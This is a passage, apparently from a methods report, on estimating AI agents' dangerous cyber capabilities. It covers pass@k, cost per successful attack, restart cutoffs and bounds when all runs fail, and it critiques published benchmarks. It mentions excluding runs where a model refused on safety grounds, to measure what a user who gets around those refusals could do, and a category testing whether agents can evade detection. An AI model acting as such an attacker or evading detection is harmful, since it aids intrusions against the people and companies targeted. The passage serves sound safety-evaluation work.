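Both 92% and 83% look far more precise than ten runs can justify. Because pass@k rises with p, an evaluator can convert the exact interval for p, here 7% to 65%, by applying 1 − (1 − p)^5 to each end, which gives an interval for pass@5 of 29% to more than 99%. The formula that gives 92% also returns exactly 100% whenever fewer than k runs failed, because every group of k runs then contains a success. Six successes in ten runs therefore give an estimated pass@5 of 100%, which is misleading because the converted interval starts at 78%.

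The n in the formula has to be the number of runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators of coding agents who instead use the number of test cases applied to a single submission. If an agent makes one run and its program passes three of ten tests, their calculation would give a pass@5 of 92%, even though the agent failed the run.

### The probability that every run succeeds

A similar-looking measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. For independent runs it equals p^k, and the same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs is all successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, while the estimated pass@8 is 100%.

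*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to estimate that chance precisely. The exact interval for p is 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a pass^8 of 0.2% to about 82%. Putting the observed rate into p^k would give 17%, but this shortcut is biased upwards for pass^k.

Developers use pass^k to find out whether customers can rely on an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. For any success rate strictly between 0 and 100%, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero as k grows, so either number can be interpreted only if k is reported. A low pass^k does not show that an agent is safe on a dangerous task if an attacker can retry. For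 example, the agent with 3 successes in 10 runs has an estimated pass^5 of zero, even though it completed the task three times.

### Averaging task by task

When a test covers several tasks, the evaluator should estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates. Averaging the success rates first and calculating pass@k from the mean gives the wrong answer. If an agent never succeeds at one task and succeeds at another 60% of the time, its pass@5 is 0% on the first and 99% on the second, an average of 49%. The mean success rate is 30%, which would imply a pass@5 of 83%. The mean rate doesn't show that extra runs are useless on the first task and mostly unnecessary on the second.

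Converting a mean success rate into pass@k also gives the wrong answer on real data. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, with three runs each. GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities in an average run. It exploited 31 of them at least once and 17 at least twice, which implies that it exploited 14 in exactly one run, 12 in two and 5 in all three. Pass@3 over the whole set is therefore 31/110, or 28%, and pass^3 is 5/110, or under 5%. Someone who converted the mean rate of 16.1% would have reported a pass@3 of 41%.

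Pooling tasks makes pass@k too high, and putting a task's observed success rate into the definition makes that task's pass@k too low. An evaluator who makes both mistakes can't assume they will cancel.

### When k is larger than n

The unbiased formula is undefined when k exceeds n, because k runs can't be drawn without replacement from a smaller sample. For a single task, pass@k can still be estimated by assuming that runs are independent, since the success probability p then determines pass@k for every k. After 3 successes in 10 runs, even the lower confidence limit for p gives a pass@50 of about 97%.

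Extrapolation is much less reliable when successes are rare. Suppose all ten runs fail. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would forecast a pass@100 of 90%, but one with the equally standard Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 100%, would forecast about 70%. Ten failures are so little evidence about a hundred further runs that the forecast depends largely on the prior.

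For a set of tasks, pass@k also depends on how the success rate varies between tasks. If an evaluator runs each task once and half of the runs succeed, the agent might have a 50% success rate on every task, which would make pass@2 75%. Or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and never at the rest, which would make pass@2 50%. The evaluator could not distinguish these cases by adding more tasks with one run each. A second run on each task would be enough to estimate pass@2, but not pass@3.

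Singh and Singh (2026) prove more generally, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, that n runs per task leave a range of possible values for pass@k when k is larger than n, apart from some special cases, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Expanding (1 − p)^k shows that pass@k for a population of tasks depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. The success counts from n runs per task determine only the first n of these averages.

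One analysis used a public dataset with 10,000 attempts at each problem by two older open models to calculate which pass@1000 values would be consistent with 16 runs per problem, ignoring sampling error from the limited number of problems. For Llama-3-70B on competition programming, any value from 22% to 50% was possible, while the full data gave 29%. For the smaller Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, the range was 83% to 99.9%. With 64 runs per problem, that range shrank to within about a tenth of a percentage point of 93.3%.

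Singh and Singh mostly express these ranges as ratios between the highest and lowest probability of failure. The most extreme ratio, more than 2,600, is for Llama-3-70B on mathematics, where pass@1000 lies somewhere between 92% and almost 100%. For a question about danger, that ratio exaggerates the importance of the uncertainty, because a safety team would probably react the same way to either figure. The programming result has a ratio of only 1.5 but leaves more doubt about what an attacker could do.

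Their proof also gives a quick check that needs no computer. If a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n runs, the share unsolved after a larger number of runs, k, lies between q^(k/n) and q. Suppose 40% remain unsolved after ten runs. Pass@100 could be as low as 60%, if the agent can never do those tasks, or as high as 99.99%, if all tasks are equally hard and its failures were due to chance. The evaluator would still have to allow for error in q.

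### Forecasts for large k

A narrower forecast needs a model of how success rates vary between tasks. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most probable and then calculate

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. They also give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, since easy tasks reveal little about pass@k at large k. On programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 attempts than earlier methods did.

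The most common earlier method was to estimate pass@k for small k, plot the estimates on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the estimates are not independent, because they all come from the same runs, and that they differ in precision. The true curve may also not be straight, or may become straight only at values of k beyond the data. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

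The beta model can err in either direction. Singh and Singh fitted it to counts from 64 runs per task, and on three of their four datasets it overstated the probability of failure at k = 1000 by between 6% and 43%. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, while the estimate from many more runs was about 0.2%. The AI model had solved one of these problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, but its success rate on every other problem was above 20%. The smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for the hard one. Suites of dangerous tasks are small and can easily contain such an outlier, so a forecast from the beta model needs a check against extra runs.

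*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability, reported with an interval. In its simulations and on four sets of competition mathematics problems, this produced stable rankings of models with fewer runs than pass@k. The proposal makes sense for rankings, but pass@k is still needed to estimate what an attacker with 50 attempts could achieve. The two approaches are easy to combine. For example, a uniform prior and 3 successes in 10 runs give an expected pass@5 of 82%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 99%.

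Older work explains why straight lines fitted so well. On any one task, the probability that all k runs fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average of this probability over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough tasks have success rates close to zero. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average probability that all k runs fail is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many runs leave roughly a tenth as many tasks unsolved. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived the same behaviour from a beta distribution of failure rates. At large k, this average therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, and a small number of runs gives the least information about those tasks.

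All these forecasts treat runs as independent attempts with a fixed success rate. They could be too low for attackers who revise their prompts after each failure, a case Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude.

### The best run or the average

Researchers who test stochastic optimizers argued about a similar choice two decades ago. In 2002, Eiben and Jelasity complained that their field compared algorithms by average performance. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes their argument that a practical user often wants the best solution from several runs, or from several days of computing, and has little interest in the average. Eiben and Jelasity therefore recommended reporting the best result.

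Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, rejected that recommendation. According to *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation* (Ivković, Jakobović and Golub, 2016), they objected that another researcher cannot reproduce an observed best. The best result also tends to improve with the number of runs, so a team that runs an algorithm a thousand times will usually beat a team that runs it ten times. Birattari and Dorigo conceded that users may legitimately run an algorithm many times and keep the best solution, and that a sound method should account for this.

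For tasks that an agent either completes or does not, reporting pass@k with a stated k resolves most of the dispute. Pass@k measures what Eiben and Jelasity cared about, yet it is a fixed property of the agent and the task, like p, the probability that a single run succeeds. Laboratories with 20 and 200 runs estimate the same pass@5, but with different precision. Ivković and colleagues reached the same formula in their work on optimizers. If one run attains a given quality with probability p, then n independent runs attain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

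This answer to Birattari and Dorigo holds only if the evaluator makes clearly more than k runs. "Solved in at least one of three runs" is an unbiased estimate of pass@3, but for any single task it is still the best of three observed runs, and a second laboratory may well get the opposite result.

Graded results need a different formula. If an evaluator records how many steps of an attack each run completed, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected best result of k runs. Sort the n results from lowest to highest and call them x₁ to xₙ. The unbiased estimate is the sum over i of

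xᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

because C(i − 1, k − 1) groups of k runs have the i-th result as their best. Suppose five runs complete 10, 12, 15, 20 and 32 steps. The mean is 17.8 and the observed best is 32, while the expected best of three runs is 26.7.

Pass@k requires a choice of k, and a large k can hide real differences between agents. If two agents have success rates of 2% and 10% per attempt, their chances of at least one success are about 10% and 41% at k = 5, but both exceed 99% at k = 300. The difference between 2% and 10% would still matter a great deal to an attacker with only one attempt.

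The choice of k can also change which agent an evaluator should test. Ivković and colleagues observe that large variation between runs can be an advantage when only the best run counts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who measures p at a low temperature and converts it to pass@100 may therefore underestimate an attacker who raises the temperature.

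A single best run is worth reporting only when its result beats every known one. Ivković and colleagues recommend reporting such a solution as information about the problem more than about the algorithm. Similarly, a working exploit for a browser that nobody had broken should be reported as information about the browser more than about the agent.

### What dangerous-capability reports publish

Recent evaluations of hacking ability follow no common convention. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on three benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether agents can write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. SCONE-bench measures how much simulated money an agent can steal from faulty smart contracts (programs that manage funds on a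 blockchain). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports results on three suites of its own. The table also includes the AgentCyberRange results and the UK AI Security Institute's results on its own cyber range.

| Evaluation | Runs per task | Published result | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Usually 10 | Number of successes, average steps completed | Band from worst run to best |
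| AgentCyberRange | 3 | One run, mean of three, any of three | Band from worst run to best |
| ExploitBench | 3 in each of two variants | Best level in three runs, mean abilities shown, any success in either variant | None stated |
| ExploitGym | Not stated | Number of tasks solved | None stated |
| SCONE-bench | 8 | Money stolen, best of eight | 90% bootstrap interval |
| FrontierCyber | Not stated | Number solved, success by difficulty | None stated |
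| CyScenarioBench | Not stated | Average success rate, number solved at least once | None stated |
| Atomic Challenges | Not stated | Average success rate, number solved at least once | None stated |

AgentCyberRange is the most informative of these because it reports both the average and the maximum, but its labels are easy to misread. The "Pass@3 (Avg.)" column gives the mean success rate over three runs, which estimates pass@1 under the usual definition. The "Pass@3 (Max)" column gives what most researchers would call pass@3. A reader who mistook the average column for pass@3 would think GPT-5.5 found 16% of the web vulnerabilities within three runs, when it found 28%.

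Another column gives the result of a single run, which changes the ranking on the benchmark's second track. That track tests how far agents can spread through a company network once they are inside. Claude Opus 4.7 ties for fourth among the six agents when ranked by a single run (12.2%), but comes second by both mean (15.0%) and maximum (22.0%). Kimi-2.6 also scored 12.2% in its single run, but its mean was only 5.7% and its maximum was 12.2%, so that run was evidently its best.

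Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. This is sensible for measuring what the model could do for someone who gets around its refusals. But the published rates then describe only runs without a refusal, and if nobody replaced the missing runs, the maximum for some tasks comes from fewer than three runs.

ExploitBench shows how a count of successes can combine different agents. One variant of its scaffold adds prompts that urge the model to keep working or to finish before its budget runs out, and the other doesn't. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across both variants, so a flaw counts if any of six runs by two slightly different agents succeeded. This count fairly represents an attacker who would try both set-ups, but it isn't comparable with a pass@3 from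 one of them. The main conclusion still holds, because no other model achieved full code execution in either set-up.

On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model, counting the best result observed in eight trials (k = n = 8). The 90% interval comes from resampling model-revenue pairs. If each pair already contains the best of eight trials, the interval can't show how much the total would change if Anthropic repeated the trials.

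In one report, Irregular gives both average success rates and counts of tasks solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%. These averages can be compared. GPT-6 Astra also solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but that count is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of runs, which Irregular does not give, and there is no corresponding count for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Atomic Challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once. It succeeded on every run in two of the three categories and on 52% of runs in the third, which tests whether an agent can evade detection. Both unsolved tasks must therefore be evasion tasks, which matters more for judging the threat than the total does.

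The number of runs also limits which comparisons a developer can make over time. If a developer gives one model 30 runs per challenge and the next model ten, it can compare them on pass@10 but not on pass@30. A perfect score on one challenge is also weaker evidence with ten runs, because the exact lower confidence limit on the success rate is 69%, compared with 88% for 30 runs.

### Who recognises the successful run

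Running an agent several times helps only if you can tell which run succeeded, and pass@k assumes you can. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score obtained when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k samples.

The paper's data show how much the benefit of extra attempts depends on being able to pick out a correct one. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, and the hidden tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When the choice was made without the tests, by taking the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the other 99 attempts was lost.

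An imperfect check also limits how much repeated runs can help. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, and an attacker's check accepts every success but also 5% of failures, then the accepted results from 1,000 runs would include about 20 successes and 49 failures. An attacker who acts on the first accepted result would be right only 29% of the time, however many runs they can make, even though pass@200 is 98%.

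Even an exploit that an attacker has checked in private may fail against a live target. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, so its reliability is often critical. ExploitBench tests reliability by replaying advanced exploits with the program's memory arranged in different random ways. If an agent has a 90% chance of producing an exploit within 100 runs, and the exploit then works half the time on a live target, the attacker's overall chance of success is 45%.

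## Measuring what a success costs when runs can be repeated

Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker gets a known number of tries. An attacker who can retry freely is limited mainly by money, so the relevant measure is how much they should expect to spend before the agent succeeds. Researchers who benchmark stochastic optimizers have measured the equivalent quantity since the 1990s, and their formula applies to agents almost unchanged.

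### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

An optimizer tests candidate solutions one after another, and the best one found so far improves as it goes on. Researchers can summarise this progress by fixing a budget, say 10,000 candidates, and recording how good the best solution found within it is. Or they can fix a target quality and record how many candidates the optimizer tests before reaching it.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO* for fixing the target rather than the budget. COCO is a software platform that runs optimizers on standard test problems and analyses the results. Their main reason is that the number of candidates an algorithm tests before reaching a target is easy to interpret. If algorithm A needs a tenth as many as B, A is ten times faster. If A instead finishes a fixed budget with half the error of B, we can't tell how much better A is, because halving the error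 may be trivial on one problem and nearly impossible on another. They count candidates rather than seconds because seconds also depend on the computer, the programming language and the coding style.

The same difficulty arises with agents. The 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, differ in difficulty, so an agent that averages 11 steps is not half as capable in any useful sense as one that averages 22. But if one agent completes the whole attack with 300 million tokens and another needs 600 million at the same price per token, the second costs twice as much to use. Partial progress is still useful, because one run can show the cost of reaching several targets. For example, a run that gets stuck at step 22 shows what the agent spent to reach steps 5, 10 and 20.

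Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of target determines how difficult the problem is. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) describes a later method that needs no targets set in advance. For a dangerous task, the target is usually easy to choose, since it is the harmful act itself.

A run that ends before reaching the target gives only a lower bound on the cost of reaching it, as Hansen and colleagues note in their description of the platform. Leaving these runs out would understate an unreliable agent's cost per success.

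### Expected cost per success

Imagine someone who runs an agent from a fresh start, again and again, until it succeeds. Each run succeeds with probability p, so the chance of exactly j failures before the first success is (1 − p)^j · p, and the average number of failures is (1 − p)/p. This person pays for all the failures and then for one success. The expected cost per success is therefore

E[cost of a success] + ((1 − p)/p) · E[cost of a failure],

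where E stands for the long-run average.

To estimate this from c successes in n runs, the evaluator replaces p with c/n, which turns (1 − p)/p into (n − c)/c. Multiplying that by the average cost of the n − c failures gives the total cost of the failures divided by c. The average cost of a success is also a total divided by c, so the formula reduces to

total cost of all runs / number of successes.

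Hansen and colleagues call this the average runtime and trace it to a 1997 paper by Kenneth Price. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 1998) uses the same estimate. A Las Vegas algorithm takes a random amount of time but never returns a wrong answer. An agent fits this description if the user can reliably recognise its successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The successes use 60 million tokens each, and the failures use their full budget of 100 million. The total is 3 × 60 + 7 × 100 = 880 million tokens, or about 293 million per success. Reporting only the successful runs' average of 60 million would understate the tokens used per success by a factor of almost five.

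The estimate is rough because there were so few successes. One fewer would have raised it to 460 million tokens, and one more would have lowered it to 210 million. Using the ends of the exact 95% interval for p, 7% and 65%, in the formula gives a range of about 110 million to 1.46 billion tokens. This range still leaves out the uncertainty in the average number of tokens used by successful and failed runs.

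### Simulated restarts

An average doesn't show how much the cost varies between attackers. Hansen and colleagues estimate the whole distribution by simulating restarts with the recorded runs. In the example, the evaluator lists the ten runs with their costs and results, then draws one at random. If that run failed, they note its cost, put it back and draw again. When they draw a success, they add its cost and stop. The sum is the cost of one simulated campaign, and the evaluator repeats the procedure a thousand times or more.

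In the example, 30% of campaigns succeed on the first run and use 60 million tokens. The median campaign uses 160 million, and about two thirds use less than the average of 293 million. A few campaigns with many failed runs raise the average above the median. An attacker who wants a 99% chance of success needs a budget of 1.26 billion tokens, more than four times the average.

Hoos and Stützle show that the mean running time alone is a poor basis for setting such a budget. In their example, an algorithm's running time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds each, and the goal is a 99% chance of success. With only the mean, a researcher must allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee this. Knowing the standard deviation too lowers the figure to 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the running times follow an exponential distribution lowers it to 460. Hoos and Stützle therefore recommend using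 the runs already made to record the full run-time distribution, meaning the share of runs that have succeeded by each point in time.

The spread of simulated campaigns is not a confidence interval for the average cost. The evaluator can bootstrap one by calculating the cost per success in each resampled set of ten runs, but this works badly when there are few successes. In the example, 2.8% of the sets contain no successes, so their cost is undefined and the 95% interval has no upper end. It is safer to convert the exact interval for p, as above.

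The results of simulated restarts also depend heavily on when failed runs stop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model usually used up its token limit when it failed, while another called a tool for giving up long before that. Their successful runs used similar numbers of tokens. If the failures in the example had stopped at 20 million tokens instead of 100 million, the success rate would have been the same, but the number of tokens per success would have been 107 million.

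If an agent never succeeds, the simulated campaign never ends and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator can still report how much they spent. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### Dollars per successful attack

Irregular proposes expected cost per success as a measure for cyber evaluations. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. COCO's average runtime is the same ratio, but it counts tested candidates instead of dollars. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses "cost-of-pass", the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, which gives the same number as Irregular's measure.

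Irregular illustrates the measure with a leading model's results on two of its challenges. In one, the agent had to exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In the other, it had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many attackers can afford these sums.

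That conclusion is reasonable for attackers who can retry, but both prices need error bars. Irregular does not give the number of runs. One success in 24 runs would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the exact interval for the success rate would put the corresponding price between about $160 and $39,000.

Irregular also treats a task with no successes as a likely capability threshold, and any success rate above zero as a question of price. This gives too much weight to the first success, because the same agent would have had a 50% chance of failing the cryptographic challenge 40 times in a row.

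A low price per success can also come with a low success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran several models three times each on 39 hacking challenges from the benchmark Cybench, mostly with a limit of $2.10 a run. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest price, $0.42, but solved only 9.4%. It refused to continue in 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing. If it refuses certain challenges every time, retrying will not solve them. The price per solved challenge is therefore informative only alongside the success rate and the number of refusals.

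The total cost and the number of successes should also cover the same runs. Kassianik and colleagues appear to have divided the cost of all three passes through the benchmark by the number of challenges solved in an average pass. Their total for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58, but a single pass of 39 runs, with a limit of $2.10 per run, could cost at most about $82. If they did make this error, a successful run cost about a third of the published figure. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but comparisons with Irregular's prices would be wrong.

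### How long to let each run continue

The price also depends on the cutoff, the point at which the evaluator stops an unfinished run. In the example, suppose the three successes used 40, 60 and 80 million tokens, which keeps their average at 60 million. The evaluator can then calculate from the same ten runs what a lower cutoff would have produced:

| Cutoff per run | Successes | Total tokens | Tokens per success |
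| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 0 | 200 million | undefined |
| 40 million | 1 | 400 million | 400 million |
| 60 million | 2 | 580 million | 290 million |
| 80 million | 3 | 740 million | 247 million |
| 100 million | 3 | 880 million | 293 million |

The user pays for many runs that stop just before they would have succeeded if the cutoff is low, and for continuing runs that won't succeed if it is high.

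AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports this pattern in real evaluations by AISI and Irregular. Each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks, with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens a run at AISI and 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop) at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks had their first success between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On a selection of difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the cutoff increased.

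The experiment was affordable, with an average run costing AISI about $10 and none costing more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. AISI cautions that there were too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so it is uncertain exactly where the lowest price falls. The tasks were also all in cybersecurity. In software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro increased the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

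Logarithmic growth by itself implies that long runs are an inefficient way to get successes. Suppose an agent first succeeds at around 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points with each doubling. Its success rate is 5% at a cutoff of 2 million tokens, 10% at 4 million and 30% at 64 million. After allowing for the tokens that successful runs save by finishing early, the agent uses about 39 million tokens per success at the first cutoff, 38 million at the second and 164 million at the third, so the cutoff with the highest success rate is also the least efficient of the three.

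### What restart theory predicts

The theory of restarts for randomized algorithms explains when a shorter cutoff saves money. Let T be the cost at which a run would succeed if it could continue indefinitely, and let F(c) be the probability that T is at most c. If the user stops every run at cutoff c and starts afresh, the expected cost per success is

E[min(T, c)] / F(c).

The numerator is the average cost of a run, because each run ends at its success or at the cutoff, whichever comes first.

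Hoos and Stützle compare the run-time distribution with an exponential one. When running times are exponential, an unfinished run has the same chance of succeeding in the next minute however long it has already lasted, so the cutoff doesn't affect the expected time to a success, apart from any overhead of restarting. Restarting helps if that chance falls with time because the algorithm tends to get stuck, but it throws away useful work if the chance rises because early work prepares the solution.

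One of their examples is an algorithm that solves a problem in about 9% of runs, even very long ones. Restarting it every 57 steps made it about 24% faster than a competitor that would eventually have succeeded on every run. A low success rate on a large budget therefore doesn't mean that each success must take a lot of time or money. Irregular's network challenge may be another example, since the average cost was $7.15 for successful runs and $40.18 for all runs. If every success there cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success instead of $965.

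In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the best restart strategies for Las Vegas algorithms. If the user knows the run-time distribution, stopping every unsuccessful run at the cutoff that minimises the formula above gives the lowest possible expected total run time. Without any knowledge of the distribution, the user can try runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in any convenient unit. The expected total run time of this schedule exceeds the lowest possible by at most a logarithmic factor.

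The schedule has to include ever longer runs because some tasks have a minimum length. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that for any fixed cutoff below the total budget, there are run-time distributions for which one uninterrupted run does better. For example, no model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The evidence so far suggests that an attacker who made a hundred runs of 10 million tokens would use a billion tokens without completing the task.

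Restarting too early also fails for coding agents. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to simulate stopping an agent after 20,000 tokens and replacing the run with another on the same task. The simulations varied the total budget and the stopping rule, and in 216 of 224 configurations, letting the original run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens. A trained predictor could not help, because at 20,000 tokens it distinguished successful from failed runs on the same task no better than chance. Nearly all runs were still active at that point, so the restarts mostly discarded useful exploration. The budgets were at most 100,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of AISI's. The study is therefore good evidence against early restarts, but it doesn't settle whether to stop a run that has gone on far longer than successful ones usually do.

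In a small sample, the cutoff that appears to use the fewest tokens per success always falls exactly where one of the observed successes finished, as it does at 80 million tokens in the table. The estimate at that cutoff is therefore too optimistic, and evaluators should check it with new runs. Estimating results at several cutoffs from one set of runs also assumes that the agent behaves the same whatever its budget. *Z2-8177 — Interim report* warns that this assumption fails for some optimizers, and it could also fail for an agent that knows its token limit and plans accordingly.

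Averaging over tasks can make one cutoff look best even when no single task has a best cutoff. Hoos and Stützle found this in a set of logic problems where every problem had roughly exponential running times, but the averaged curve seemed to have a best cutoff at about 750 steps. Suppose that with each million tokens, an agent has a 10% chance of solving one task and a 0.1% chance of solving another. At any cutoff, it uses an average of 10 million tokens per success on the first task and 1 billion on the second. If the evaluator runs both tasks equally often and pools the results, the average rises from 20 million tokens per success at a cutoff of 1 million to 56 million at a cutoff of 50 million. The short cutoff looks more efficient only because nearly all its successes come from the easier task.

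This may explain part of the pattern that AISI and Irregular observed, since they combined several challenges. AISI suggests that evaluators use the lowest point of the curve as the cutoff to avoid overspending. That is sensible for estimating the price of a task the agent can already do, but risky for finding out what the agent can do at all, because the hardest tasks may need a larger budget.

When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per run, its success rate on Cybench rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Each additional success cost about four and a half times as much as an earlier one. Someone looking only for cheap successes would keep the lower limit, but a safety evaluator would want to know which challenges the agent solved only with the higher one.

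### Where a price per success misleads

The formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged. Suppose instead that each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then close the route for good. The attacker eventually gets in with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With the 1.7% success rate from Irregular's cryptographic challenge and d = 10%, the attacker has a 15% chance of succeeding before being shut out. An attacker who can move on to another company still pays about $224 per success, but one who wants to enter a particular company is shut out 85% of the time, however much they are willing to spend. Irregular therefore recommends using cost per success for attackers who try many targets, and the success rate when detection has serious consequences.

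Differences between targets create a similar gap. If an agent's success rate is 10% at half of all companies and 1% at the other half, an attacker who picks a new company at random for each run needs about 18 runs per success on average. An attacker who must keep attacking the same company needs an average of 10 or 100 runs, depending on the company, so the overall average is 55. If the agent can never succeed at some companies, the second attacker's expected number of runs is infinite. Srinivasan and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same software task mostly had the same outcome, so evaluators should calculate the cost of a success separately for each task and not assume that retries on a failed task will succeed at the average rate.

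Real attackers may also pay less than estimates from independent runs suggest, because they can keep useful work from a failed attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) reports that stopping unpromising runs and passing their edits to a new run raised one coding agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing reached only 66.8%. When attempts build on each other in this way, the formula for independent runs no longer applies, and the evaluator has to measure the cost of the whole sequence.

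Model fees may be only part of the cost. Kassianik and colleagues' figures exclude computing infrastructure and staff time. At a success rate of 1.7%, each success takes about 59 runs. If a person paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes setting up and checking each run, their time adds about $490 to the $224 in model fees. Skilled groups can automate much of this work, but an unskilled attacker may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's scaffold however much they spend.

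Prices also go out of date. In Irregular's example, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular recommends reporting tokens as well as dollars so that readers can update the figure. Token counts can change too. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, including AISI's cyber challenges. A developer who judges a model safe because an attack costs $100,000 therefore needs to repeat the calculation when prices fall or a better scaffold appears, even if the model has not changed.

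## What can be claimed when every run fails

When an agent fails every run, its observed success rate is zero and its cost per success is undefined, whether the evaluator made three runs or three thousand. The evaluator can still use the failures to calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate compatible with them at a stated confidence level. Any claim that an agent "cannot" do a task depends on this bound.

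### The exact bound and the rule of three

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can exclude every p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The highest rate left is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When an agent fails all ten of its runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its runs would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures are not enough to rule out a success rate of 25% at that confidence level.

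For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives 30% for ten runs, which is a little high, but it is accurate enough from about 30 runs.

This bound is one-sided. The exact two-sided interval for ten failures in ten runs has an upper limit of 31%, because half of its 5% error goes to the lower limit, which is always zero when every run fails.

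The first column of bounds below applies to a single run. The other two, derived in the next part, apply to attackers with 10 and 100 tries.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Upper bound on pass@10 | Upper bound on pass@100 |
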